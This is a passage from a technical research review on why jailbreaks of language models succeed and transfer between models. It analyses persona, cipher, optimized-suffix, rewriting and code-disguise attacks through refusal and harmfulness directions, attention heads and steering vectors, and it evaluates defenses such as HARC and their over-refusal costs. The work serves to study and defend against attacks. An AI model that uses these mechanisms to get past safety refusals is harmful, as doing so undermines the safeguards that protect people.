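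Llama's identical refusal rates could mean that both kinds of disguised request were at (−1, 3). But a readout that refuses anything far from $y=0$ would also produce identical rates, even if the two kinds were still at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Replies alone can't distinguish these cases. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to explain the result with a probe but withdrew the attempt, and they leave open whether the model loses the information about harm or just doesn't use it.

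*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) has a result closer to the separable case. It reports that simple classifiers could tell harmless inputs, refused inputs and successful jailbreaks apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. This comparison differs slightly from the one in the worked example. A classifier might recognize the jailbreaks by their disguise, so a full test would also need harmless requests in the same disguise.

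### What it means for no rule to work

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token of a standard transformer, both before and after training. They also found no identical activations in billions of comparisons on six models. In principle, then, some rule for judging a prompt from its activations always exists, because one could recover the whole prompt from them and judge that.

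Such a rule may be useless in practice. Suppose the disguised requests are at (−1, 3.01) if harmful and (−1, 2.99) if harmless. The rule "refuse if $y$ is above 3" separates them, but if rewording a request typically shifts $y$ by 0.1, the rule will fail on the next version of the same prompt.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a more precise way to put this. They measure information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted readouts:

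$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z).$$

Here $Z$ is the representation and $Y$ is the property of interest, such as whether a request is harmful. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the best readout in $\mathcal V$ predicts $Y$ without $Z$, and the second is the uncertainty that remains with $Z$. If half of the disguised requests are harmful, the first term is 1 bit. With the points at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), readouts that use only $x$ can extract 0 bits, while those that use both coordinates can extract 1 bit.

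*Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if $\mathcal V$, the set of allowed readouts, includes every possible function, then two representations that match one-to-one are equally good. A representation can therefore be flawed only relative to a limited set of readouts. For jailbreaks, the relevant set is the functions that the rest of the model can compute, or can learn to compute from a realistic number of examples. A researcher's probe may be weaker or stronger than the rest of the model.

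### Fine-tuning moves the points

The worked example changed the readout and kept the points fixed, but fine-tuning usually adjusts parameters throughout the model, so it changes both $f$ and $g$. If both kinds of disguised request start near (−1, 3), training might move the harmful ones to (−1, 5) and the harmless ones to (−1, 1). The rule "refuse if $2x+y$ is above 0" would then work, with scores of 3 for the harmful requests and −1 for the harmless ones. A flaw in a representation is therefore a flaw in the model as currently trained, and more training examples may repair it.

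How far the points move depends on the training. Angell and colleagues found that distillation moved them substantially, while Zhao and colleagues found that their fine-tuning hardly changed how models represented harmfulness.

Researchers can separate the two effects by using the same disguised examples twice, once to train a new readout on the model's existing activations and once to fine-tune the whole model. If the new readout works on unseen requests, the representation was already adequate. If only fine-tuning the whole model works, training repaired an inadequate representation. If neither works, the flaw may be one that this kind of training can't fix, such as interference between features in superposition.

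*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that comes closer to changing only the readout. It learns which attention heads to adjust and by how much. When plain requests were its only harmful training examples, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, with an over-refusal rate of 10.3%. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training examples made almost no difference (96.6% and 10.1%). In *WildTeaming at Scale*, by contrast, plain examples did little against disguised requests. The two projects used different models and attacks, but their results suggest that some models already have the information they need to refuse. This evidence is inconclusive because adjusting a head also changes the activations in every later layer.

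### What each view predicts

Jailbreak transfer between models of the same family is consistent with every explanation, since the models may share both representations and safety training. Transfer helps distinguish the explanations when the models have similar representations but different safety training, or the reverse.

Testing whether harm is readable during an attack requires a suitable probe. In the worked example, a probe trained only on plain requests would learn to use $x$ and make the same mistakes as the model. The probe needs both harmful and harmless disguised examples. Mishra and colleagues raise a further problem by describing a probe's score as a mixture,

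$$s=aJ+bP+\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is a judgment of the request, $P$ reflects the model's tendency to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $b$ is large, a jailbreak that makes refusal less likely will lower the score even if the judgment stays the same.

The same difficulty affects the evidence on over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that simple classifiers separated normal from malicious prompts well but did poorly on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. The models may represent such prompts poorly, or the classifiers may have learned too narrow a rule. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, representations of similar prompts were closer to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful ones, which suggests that the problem is in the readout.

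The table shows what each view predicts in its pure form. The representation view's prediction about added examples assumes that the points stay fixed. Tests of the first three rows are in the sections "What the transfer of jailbreaks between models shows", "What a model represents while it is being jailbroken" and "Whether further training closes the gap".

| | Safety training is too narrow | The representation is flawed | Refusal doesn't depend on the recognized harm |
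|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Jailbreaks transfer between models with the same gaps in safety training, if both can understand the prompt | Jailbreaks transfer between models with similar representations, even if their safety training differs | Jailbreaks transfer between models whose refusals depend on the same signals; similar representations are not enough |
| Readability of harm during an attack | A probe trained on the new kind of prompt can detect harm; one trained on plain requests may miss it | Even a probe trained on the new kind of prompt cannot reliably separate harmful from harmless | A probe can detect harm, and the model may identify it when asked, but changing that signal has little effect on refusal |
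| Added examples | Examples of a disguise fix that disguise and close relatives, but leave other gaps | Refusing more disguised attacks means refusing more harmless requests in the same disguise | Training that ties refusal to the existing harm signal also helps against new disguises, perhaps with plain examples alone |
| Over-refusal | The model refuses harmless requests that resemble its refusal examples; harmless examples in the same format correct this | The model refuses harmless requests that it represents like harmful ones, and probes make the same mistakes | The model refuses some requests that its own activations represent as harmless |

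## What the transfer of jailbreaks between models shows

Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations, and that making two models more similar improves transfer. These results would show that jailbreaks work because of flawed representations only if the similarity causes the transfer and what similar models share is a flaw. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

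### Sharing a representation without sharing a flaw

In the earlier worked example, a model trained only on plain requests learned to refuse when $x$ was above 0, so it answered disguised harmful requests at (−1, 3). A second model with the same representation and safety training would learn the same rule and answer the same requests. A third model that had seen more of this disguise in pretraining might put those requests at (1, 3), where it would refuse them under the same rule.

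The jailbreak transfers between the two similar models and fails on the third, as Angell and colleagues would predict. But the representation that the first two share is not flawed, since a better rule using it would sort every request correctly. Safety training extends to new prompts that a model represents like the ones it trained on, so models with similar representations and similar safety examples will tend to have similar gaps.

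The safety-training view therefore also predicts better transfer between similar models, if their safety training was similar. All 20 models in the study had safety training, and its content may well have been similar, since training on plain harmful requests is the obvious place to start. The ICLR abstract states that transfer is not a byproduct of safety training, but comparing only safety-trained models can't rule out that it is.

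Angell, who said in the February talk that jailbreaks exploit a lack of generalization, doesn't seem to make so sharp a distinction. One remedy he is working on, consistency training, teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Working on it would make little sense if he thought training couldn't fix the flaw.

### Common causes

A third factor could also cause both the similarity between models and the transfer of jailbreaks. Models in the same family may share not only pretraining text and refusal examples but also tendencies, such as how readily they continue an answer once it has begun, especially since developers often distill the smaller models from the larger ones.

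The 20 models make 57 pairs within a family and 133 across families. A clear correlation among the 133 cross-family pairs would weaken this explanation but not rule it out, because developers of different families draw training data from the same web and can copy each other's safety methods.

An audience member at Angell's talk raised the example of a Llama model just before and just after refusal training. The two versions are similar, but a jailbreak's strength on the earlier one does little to predict whether it will work on the later one. The earlier version answers harmful requests whether or not they are disguised, so nearly every jailbreak it can understand is strong against it. Only some of those jailbreaks work on the later version.

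The two models in that pair would be very similar on harmless prompts, but jailbreaks would transfer poorly between them. Angell's data contained no such pair, though a sample of only safety-trained models could hardly have included one.

Angell replies that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass. That is a good reason to think the correlation isn't a fluke, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Among children, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Measuring the shoes carelessly would make that correlation harder to find, but finding it anyway wouldn't show that big feet help children read.

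Measuring similarity on harmless prompts also avoids a nearly circular correlation. The questioner had suggested using harmful requests and jailbreaks instead, but late in the network, the activations for such prompts partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Two models that refuse the same prompts would count as similar for that reason alone. Angell and colleagues were right to avoid this, but it doesn't answer the counterexample.

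### What distillation passes on

The distillation experiment controls for common causes better than the correlation does, because it changes how similar a given pair of models is. But a student that imitates thousands of its teacher's replies also picks up their tone, caveats and openings. Qi and colleagues found that the first few words of a reply largely determine whether a safety-trained model refuses, so a student that learns to open replies as its teacher does could also pick up some of the teacher's behavior under attack.

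An audience member suggested three possible explanations to Angell: distillation might remove a weakness in the student, it might transfer the teacher's robustness, or any further training might have a similar effect, regardless of where the replies came from. The questioner said that using a teacher without that robustness would help distinguish between these explanations. Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to choose. He hypothesizes that the representations carry both safety and weaknesses, so a student that becomes more like its teacher can become either safer or more vulnerable.

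In the talk's most striking example, the student model, Qwen, became safer, resisting a role-play attack after training on Llama's harmless replies. But by Angell's account, this attack worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models and had the biggest gap in success between models of any attack in the set. It therefore left the most room for a student to become like its teacher, which makes it a poor guide to how distillation affects jailbreaks in general.

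The reverse case would be more informative. If the role-play attack began to work on Llama after Llama was fine-tuned on Qwen's harmless replies, robustness from extra training could not explain the change. But fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken refusals, so the experiment would need a control in which Llama is fine-tuned on its own replies for just as long.

### Why personas transfer and ciphers don't

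Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. Angell and colleagues report that persona prompts, which use role-play, transfer far more often than ciphers. Angell added in the talk that optimized strings transfer less well than earlier work had suggested. The paper's explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. If so, flaws in shared representations can't explain why ciphers work.

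A simpler explanation is that some models can't read the cipher. In an example from Angell, a model misunderstood a harmful request with its vowels removed and explained how to use an ordinary program for logging in to another computer. The models in the study differed so much in size that their ability to read such text must have varied greatly. Wei and colleagues had found the same problem with Base64.

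Personas also succeed more often than ciphers, and that alone makes them transfer more. Suppose personas work on 50% of requests to every model and ciphers on 5%, and that success with a request on one model doesn't help predict success with it on another. Then 50% of the personas that work on the source model will also work on the target, compared with 5% of the ciphers, so personas will transfer ten times as often.

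The same arithmetic affects the AUROC that Angell and colleagues used. With equal numbers of personas and ciphers, and scores of either 0 or 1, the AUROC in this example is about 0.63, where 0.5 means no relation. It is above 0.5 only because personas work better than ciphers on both models. This raises the AUROC for every pair of models, so it doesn't by itself explain why the AUROC is higher for similar pairs. But if similar models tend to be able to read the same ciphers, part of the correlation could come from that shared ability.

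Personas and ciphers may work for different reasons, and the pattern fits Wei and colleagues' two causes well. Developers train every chatbot to be helpful and to play along with harmless fiction, so a persona, which sets helpfulness against refusal, should work on many models. A cipher works only on a model that can read it but whose safety training doesn't cover it, a combination that varies more from model to model.

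However, a single weakness would also produce this pattern if ciphers could exploit it only in models able to decode them. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks also helps to block quite different classes, which suggests a common mechanism. Researchers could test this by measuring transfer only among models that demonstrably decode a given cipher, and correcting for how often each attack succeeds on each target. If ciphers still transferred much worse than personas, a second cause would be more likely.

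### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Models don't need similar representations for a text jailbreak to transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but jailbreaks hidden in images had failed to transfer between models that accept pictures. The researchers explain this difference by distinguishing attacks that alter the input from attacks that alter the activations directly.

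They consider a network that computes a score

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network mixes the same activations in some reversible way, given by a matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{T}w.$$

The mixing cancels out, so both networks give every input the same score, and any altered text that fools one also fools the other. But adding the same $\delta$ to both networks' activations changes the first network's score by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which may be quite different.

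For example, the first network might have activations (2, 1) and weights (1, 0), for a score of 2. An attack that adds (−3, 0) to the activations lowers the score to −1. If the second network has the same activations and weights rotated by 90 degrees, they are (−1, 2) and (0, 1), and the score is again 2. The same attack changes the activations to (−4, 2) but leaves the score at 2.

With $H$ activations and a random rotation, the effect on the second network is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first. For 4,096 activations, that ratio is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push the score in the wrong direction as in the right one.

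Rotation doesn't affect Angell and colleagues' measure, so the measure would count the two networks in the example as identical, even though their activations look nothing alike. The perfect transfer of text attacks between them is therefore compatible with the representational view.

Uneven stretching is a more serious problem for the measure. Suppose one network puts three prompts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and a second network multiplies the first number by 10 and divides the matching weight by 10. The prompt at (1, 0) moves to (10, 0), so the nearest neighbor of the prompt at (0, 0) is now the one at (0, 3). For any given input, the two networks still produce the same score. Such stretching could therefore lower the measured similarity without affecting transfer, which is one possible explanation for the dissimilar pairs with good transfer that Angell and colleagues observed.

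Gupta and colleagues then tested real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the pixels transferred among them, but attacks on the activations mostly didn't, apart from some in the first layer. For language models they used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. They optimized soft prompts against each of eight models and tried them on others with the same number of activations per token. The soft prompts worked unreliably on the model they were optimized against and almost never on a different one.

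The jailbreaks did transfer well among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned on three different datasets. These versions had nearly the same activations for the same text, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independently developed models.

Gupta and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the prompts and, like Angell and colleagues' measure, ignores rotation. Some independently developed models scored as high as 0.99, but this similarity was evidently not enough for soft prompts to transfer between them.

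The 2025 paper treats geometric alignment, a close match between the two models' activations, as one condition that allows such attacks to transfer, and does not rule out others. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, makes a stronger claim, calling it "the deciding mechanism".

The fine-tuning result gives some support to the representational view, since it shows that models can share weaknesses in their activations and that these weaknesses survive some further training on different data. But the 13 versions also share the original model's pretraining and any safety training it had, so the result can't separate the possible causes. A test of text strings on models that accept images has the same limitation. Strings optimized on two of these models succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time on the other 14, with some sign of better transfer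 between models built on the same language model.

The proof weakens the case for that view, because it means that the transfer of text jailbreaks is not in itself evidence that models have similar activations. Two models could be vulnerable to the same text because they learned the same behavior, including the same pattern of refusals, even if their internal computations differ.

### What makes an optimized string transfer

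In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find which properties of a string make it transfer. They generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried every string on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

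The study tested three predictors of whether a jailbreak string succeeds, all based on the refusal direction. The first is how far the request without the string lies along that direction. The second, called suffix push, is how far the string moves the request back along it. The third is how far the string moves the request in all other directions.

If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and adding a string moves a request from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the request starts at 5 along that direction, the push against it is 4, and the sideways shift is 3.

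| Model | Request's position along the refusal direction | Push away from refusal | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when a predictor rises by one standard deviation with the others at their average. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen and about 3 for Llama 3.2. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. Similarity in meaning between the request a string was made for and the request it was tried on had little effect on success.

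Ball and colleagues also changed the search program to favor strings with a larger push. With the best of six settings, successes on Llama 3.2 rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. This is some evidence that a larger push helps cause success, although the success rate was still only about 2%.

These results support the idea that strings act on something general inside a model, since a string made for one request can work on others with quite different meanings. But they point to the refusal direction in particular, not the model's representations as a whole. That fits the view that refusal depends on a narrow signal at least as well as it fits the view that representations are flawed. The study can't show which view is right, because a push along the refusal direction could mean that the model represents the request as less harmful or just that its tendency to refuse is weaker.

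Most of this evidence also concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen, and found that strings made on Llama worked much better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen did on Llama. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Angell and colleagues average the two directions, which would hide it.

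The strength of each model's refusals could explain why jailbreaks transfer better in one direction than the other. Suppose a jailbreak string has to shift the model's representation of a request by 5 units before Llama answers and by 2 before Qwen does, and that a given string causes about the same shift in both. Every string that works on Llama will then work on Qwen, but a string found on Qwen may cause a shift of only 3, which is too small for Llama. Safety training strongly influences those thresholds, so it affects transfer even if the strings exploit a shared representation.

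Some jailbreak strings may not exploit anything that models share. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes the limited transfer of optimized strings to overfitting, meaning that the strings depend on details of the source model's parameters.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell whether jailbreaks transfer because models share representations or because they share gaps in safety training, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could take two pretrained models that represent prompts differently, then train one copy of each on a set of safety examples, A, and another copy on a second set, B. Both sets would teach the models to refuse plain harmful requests equally well, but only set B would include requests hidden by a certain disguise. All four trained models would need to understand the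 disguise. The researchers would then look for disguised prompts that work on the first model trained on set A and try them on the other three.

| Target | Shares with the source | If only gaps in safety training matter | If only representations matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, set B | Pretrained model | Poor transfer | Good transfer |
| Model 2, set A | Safety examples | Good transfer | Poor transfer |
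| Model 2, set B | Neither | Poor transfer | Poor transfer |

The result would probably fall in between, since how widely safety examples generalize depends on the representation. Researchers would need to measure how much transfer drops when only the safety examples or only the representation changes. They would have to measure similarity after safety training, because fine-tuning can change the representations. Gupta and colleagues' results with 13 versions of Llama suggest that copies of one model can stay very similar through a few hundred steps of training on different data. Researchers would also need to test several pairs of pretrained models and correct each transfer rate for the target model's general vulnerability to attacks.

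The audience's counterexample could also improve the distillation experiment. Researchers could train one copy of the student on harmless replies from Llama before its refusal training, and another copy on harmless replies from Llama after it. The two teachers represent harmless prompts almost alike, so both students should move about equally close to Llama. If both came to resist the role-play attack, Llama's refusal training could not be the source of the resistance. If only the second did, the harmless replies must have passed on some effect of that training.

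Even if these experiments clearly showed that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations, they wouldn't prove that those representations are flawed. Jailbreaks might transfer because two models represent disguised harmful requests at the same point, even if both represent harmless requests in the same disguise at a point far away. Transfer can't distinguish that case from one where both kinds of request are at the same point. Researchers have to examine the activations during a jailbreak to tell which is true.

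## What a model represents while it is being jailbroken

If a jailbreak works by hiding the harm in a request, the model's activations along the harmfulness direction should drop. If it works by breaking the link between harm and refusal, those activations should stay high while activations along the refusal direction drop. Researchers have measured both during successful attacks and found both patterns, depending on the kind of attack.

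### A shift that many jailbreaks share

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* has the broadest comparison, covering 26 kinds of jailbreak and seven open-weight models. Most of the jailbreaks come from Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Four of the models are easy to jailbreak (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and three are versions of Llama, which are more resistant.

For each kind of jailbreak, researchers recorded a model's activations on 282 harmful requests, with and without the jailbreak, in a middle layer at the end of the instruction. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a "jailbreak vector".

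In the four easily jailbroken models, the vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and the other represented happiness.

The researchers then subtracted these vectors from the activations while the models replied to jailbreaks that had previously worked. The 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* gives detailed results for the four easily jailbroken models. Subtracting a jailbreak vector left between 0% and 14% of the attacks working on average, depending on the vector and the model, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. In the three models where they tried it, subtracting the vector derived from machine-optimized strings stopped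 every attack, including role-play written in ordinary English.

Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. The models gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of those requests, compared with at most 19% with a random vector.

These results show that the vectors share a component that affects refusal, but the jailbreaks may not all work through it. Subtracting a jailbreak vector could simply make the models much more likely to refuse any request. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiment with harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks and see whether the models refuse those too.

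Successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models, with the strongest effect in Vicuna 13B and the weakest in MPT 7B. But this drop accounts for little of what the jailbreak vectors share. The vectors remained almost as similar to each other after the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from them.

A larger drop in the signal didn't make a jailbreak more successful, either. Some of the largest drops came from prompts that asked for several poems and hid the harmful request among them, but they worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, a villainous persona lowered the signal much less but worked on 96% of requests.

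The measurement has two weaknesses. The researchers computed their harmfulness direction at the tag that closes the user's instruction, where activations may already reflect the decision to refuse. When they instead averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

They also measured the signal by cosine similarity, which can fall even if the harmfulness component stays the same. Suppose the harmfulness direction is (1, 0) and a plain request is at (12, 9). Its cosine similarity to the direction is 12/15, or 0.8. If a long persona prompt moves the request to (12, 35), the similarity falls to 12/37, or about 0.32, although the harmfulness component is still 12. This dilution may affect what the model computes, since each layer rescales the activations before using them, but it isn't the same as representing the request as harmless.

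### Three attacks with different signatures

Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately, each at the token where Zhao and colleagues had found it. They studied three kinds of successful jailbreak: a persona prompt, a request that another language model had repeatedly rewritten, and a request disguised as a programming task. The table shows the pattern for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27 of 32.

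| Prompt | Harmfulness, at the end of the instruction | Refusal, just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Plain harmless request | Low | Low |
| Persona | High | Low |
| Rewriting | Lower than for harmless requests | High |
| Code disguise | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests |

The persona result is what we would expect if the model recognizes harm but doesn't act on it. The code result looks more like a failure to represent the harm. But Chua and colleagues computed both directions from plain requests, so Llama could represent the harm in a code prompt along a direction they didn't measure, as in the earlier worked example.

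Layer 27 is one of the layers where the two directions are most distinct, but the pattern also appears at other layers. Persona prompts kept the harmfulness signal high from layer 12 to layer 28, and code prompts left it near zero throughout the network.

The three patterns are less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B. Code prompts again looked harmless, but persona and rewritten prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions. The same attack can affect two models differently, so the table may not describe models in general.

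### Harm in the answer

A model that doesn't represent a prompt as harmful might still represent the harm in its own answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues removed the refusal direction so that the models would give harmful answers to plain requests they normally refuse. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two new directions, one from the difference between harmful and harmless answers and the other from the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

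During persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were about as strong in the reply as for plain harmful requests. So Llama represented harm in its answers to rewritten prompts even though the prompts themselves had read as harmless. The harmfulness signal was weaker for code attacks but still separated their answers from harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal in the reply comes too late to change how the reply continues. This conclusion fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow alignment.

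This evidence also has limits. For each kind of attack, the researchers plotted the signal at the token in the reply where it peaked, which favors high readings. The harmful and harmless answers also differed in subject, so a direction that separates bomb-making instructions from a list of books on Roman history may respond to any mention of explosives. Harmless answers on the same subjects, such as advice on bomb disposal, would be a better comparison.

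### Answering while the refusal signal is active

Under the rewriting attack, Llama answered even though its refusal signal was high just before the reply. A refusal signal that arrives too late therefore can't explain why it answered.

Jailbreaks may work partly because something else outweighs the signal. *JailbreakScope*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by He, Wang and colleagues, studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers looked for the attention heads that contribute most directly to words of refusal, such as "Sorry", and to words of agreement, such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, a single head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and another in layer 26 for agreement.

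The table shows how active these two heads were. A value of 1 is normal activity, measured on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on plain harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Machine-optimized string | 1.00 | 0.98 |
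| Code disguise | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, attacks using rewriting or optimized strings left the refusal head fully active but made the agreement head almost as active as it is for a harmless request. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, since both tendencies are present and the model complies. It also contradicts He and colleagues' summary, which says that every attack suppresses refusal as well as strengthening agreement.

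Rewriting also left the refusal head at more than 90% of its normal activity in three of the other four models, though the agreement head's activity rose less there. These figures measure what each head contributes to the choice of words. To show that the agreement head causes the harmful answer, researchers would have to switch it off, as Deng and colleagues did with the heads they studied.

How researchers count successes may also explain part of the puzzle. He and colleagues found that models sometimes begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. For some rewritten prompts, a refusal remained the most likely opening through the last layer. In one reply to a different attack, the refusal head was active during the opening apology and then faded, and the model went on to give a useful answer. A judge that reads the whole reply would count this as a successful jailbreak, even though the refusal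 signal correctly predicted the opening. If some of the replies that Chua and colleagues studied were like this, a high refusal signal would be unsurprising.

He and colleagues also trained probes to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied them to the jailbreaks. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified nested fiction and code disguises as harmless in every layer. They classified rewritten prompts as harmless in early layers but as harmful in the final ones. The result for rewritten prompts seems to contradict the low harmfulness that Chua and colleagues found for rewriting.

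The two results are compatible if the probes measured refusal. He et al. read the activations at the last token of the prompt, and two of their three kinds of probe found directions that corresponded to words such as "Sure" and "cannot". In that case, both studies found that rewriting leaves the refusal signal high. He et al. also found a correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probes' readings and the activity of the heads, which would be less surprising if both measure whether the model is about to refuse.

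The early-layer readings deserve less weight because, even on plain requests, the probes became accurate only after about the tenth layer. But timing may matter in another way, because Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that a word's represented meaning can change after the layer where refusal appears to be decided.

### Training the two signals to rise together

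If some attacks work because harmfulness and refusal come apart, training a model to raise both together should make those attacks fail. Chua and colleagues tried this with a method they call HARC. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions. Training then reduces the penalty

$$L=\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

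If a persona prompt has a harmfulness reading of 0.4 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the readings fall short of 0.5 by 0.1 and 0.4, so the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The penalty is zero once both readings are at least 0.5. For a harmless prompt, any reading above zero adds to the penalty. The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that harm the model represents only while answering can also lead to a refusal. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals and a term that keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to what they were before.

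The table shows the results for four attacks, each with 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Persuasion | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Nested fiction | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Code disguise | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The judge's average score, converted from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen. Chua and colleagues call this average an attack success rate, but if every reply scored 2, which the judge gives for a warning or some general information, it would be 0.25 even though no reply contained a usable harmful answer.

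A model can also resist attacks by refusing nearly everything. One rival method lowered Llama's average to 0.08 but made it refuse 88% of the requests in XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. HARC lowered refusals on that test from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. On a second test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1% for Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% for Qwen.

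The trade-off was worse in larger models. HARC cut the average attack score from 0.62 to 0.06 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.52 to 0.15 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, but both models refused harmless requests more often on both tests. On the second test, Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Much of HARC's success came from ordinary refusal training. Chua and colleagues trained versions of the smaller models without the penalties on the two signals, and compared them on three of the attacks. For Llama, the refusal examples and the term protecting harmless replies lowered the average from 0.49 to 0.23, and the penalties lowered it further to 0.12. About 70% of the improvement for Llama, and about half for Qwen, didn't need the penalties.

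The study's best causal evidence is that adding the penalties reduced successful attacks while also cutting over-refusal on XSTest, from 6.5% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.6% to 2.6% for Qwen. If the penalties had only made the models more inclined to refuse, the models would have refused more harmless requests.

It is less clear which explanation of jailbreaks this supports. HARC is short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling", but its penalty raises the two readings separately on the same harmful prompts, without making one depend on the other. HARC may therefore work by improving the model's representation of harm, by strengthening refusal, or both. A cleaner test would leave the harmfulness signal unchanged and train only the refusal signal to track it.

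Chua and colleagues also left the persona attack out of the scores after training. Its activations did move toward those of plain harmful requests, but its success rate would have been the most useful to know, because harmfulness and refusal had diverged most clearly in this attack.

Harmful requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop, and their activations stayed close to those of harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the penalty has little effect on activations at right angles to both directions because there is no signal for it to amplify, but this seems doubtful, since cosine similarity changes fastest at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training examples contained none of these code prompts, and the model represents them so differently from plain harmful requests that what it learned didn't carry over. The researchers' proposed remedy, to include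 such prompts when computing the directions, would make sense under either explanation.

### One jailbreak traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Averages over many prompts can hide the order of events within a single attack. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, processes individual prompts. It uses circuit tracing, a method that breaks the model's activity into features that people can often interpret and estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word.

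One of the prompts was a jailbreak that asked how to make a bomb but disguised the word, so the model had to piece it together. The model partly complied. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a follow-up to that work, representing the word "bomb" isn't enough to make the model refuse. It starts to refuse only when it combines "make" and "bomb" into the idea of making a bomb. Once the model had begun to comply, the pressure to continue its sentence grammatically kept it going.

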